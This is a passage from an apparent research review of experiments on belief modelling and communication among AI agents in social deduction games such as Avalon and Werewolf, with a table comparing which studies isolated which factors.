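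The main limit is the number of games that can be collected with human players. Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and DeepRole, fewer than the 2,332 needed for even two conditions of 1,166 games each. Human studies will therefore have to rely more on measures that produce many observations per game, such as changes in votes and beliefs. Frozen positions also help, because one recorded game can supply dozens of tests of whether a message changes someone's vote.

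Technical details can also distort the results. When Abrahamsson and colleagues repeated their shared-memory experiment, a strict rule for reading replies excluded one model, and a different way of sending requests coincided with a change in two other models' reply format. They recommend fixing these settings in advance, along with the prompts. Gao and colleagues point out that failed replies can hurt one side more than the other. In Werewolf, the witch may miss a turn if her reply fails, while the other werewolves can make up for one werewolf's failed reply.

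### What existing studies compared

The table shows how close the main studies have come to testing each of the three claims separately.

| Study | With and without explicit beliefs | With and without talk | Belief-based and other talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, Hanabi | No, all learned agents had card beliefs | No | Partly: signals with and without explicit inference from a shared plan |
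| Serrino and colleagues, DeepRole | Partly: removed the deduction step | No | No |
| Stepputtis and colleagues, Avalon transcripts | No | Partly: role-guessing with and without the chat | No |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero | No | No, but included random messages | No, compared talk about moves with other talk |
| West and Fendt, Avalocution | No | No | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues, Among Us | Partly: with and without training to find the impostor | No | Partly: with and without a reward for changing beliefs |
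| GRAIL, Avalon | Yes | Partly: removed listening but not speaking | No |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | Yes, but this also changed when agents spoke | No | No |
| Yao and colleagues, negotiation | No | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, Werewolf | Yes | No | No |
| *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* | Yes | No | Partly: with and without a planned effect on listeners |

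None of these studies gave two groups of agents the same beliefs and changed only whether their sentences came from those beliefs. The last study in the table comes fairly close. It tested language models on the villagers' side in Werewolf with four kinds of prompt: no special instructions, instructions to keep explicit beliefs about the hidden roles, instructions to plan how their words should affect the other players, and both sets of instructions together.

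The combined prompt won more games than the plain one for every model tested, though the size of the gain varied. Planning to influence others without the explicit beliefs helped Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but substantially hurt Qwen3-4B, which did best with the combined prompt. According to the study, this is because persuasion helps only if it is aimed at the right player, and otherwise spreads mistaken suspicions. This fits the idea that talk should rest on good beliefs. But the models formed their own beliefs under each prompt, and the instructions could have changed their votes as well as their words, so the result can't be credited to the messages alone.

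*BEDA* (2025) describes a system that would suit a cleaner test. In one of its games, a keeper talks to a burglar, and a small trained model estimates how strongly each of them believes five statements about the situation. The system then selects the statements the burglar doesn't believe and passes them to a language model, which writes the keeper's next message. Because separate models estimate the beliefs and write the message, researchers could keep the estimates and the keeper's other decisions the same and change only whether the language model receives the selected statements.

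Avalocution separates its beliefs from its sentences in the same way. West and Fendt's bots would need a way to update DeepRole's table from what others say. The experiment would also need silent bots and bots that talk freely for comparison.
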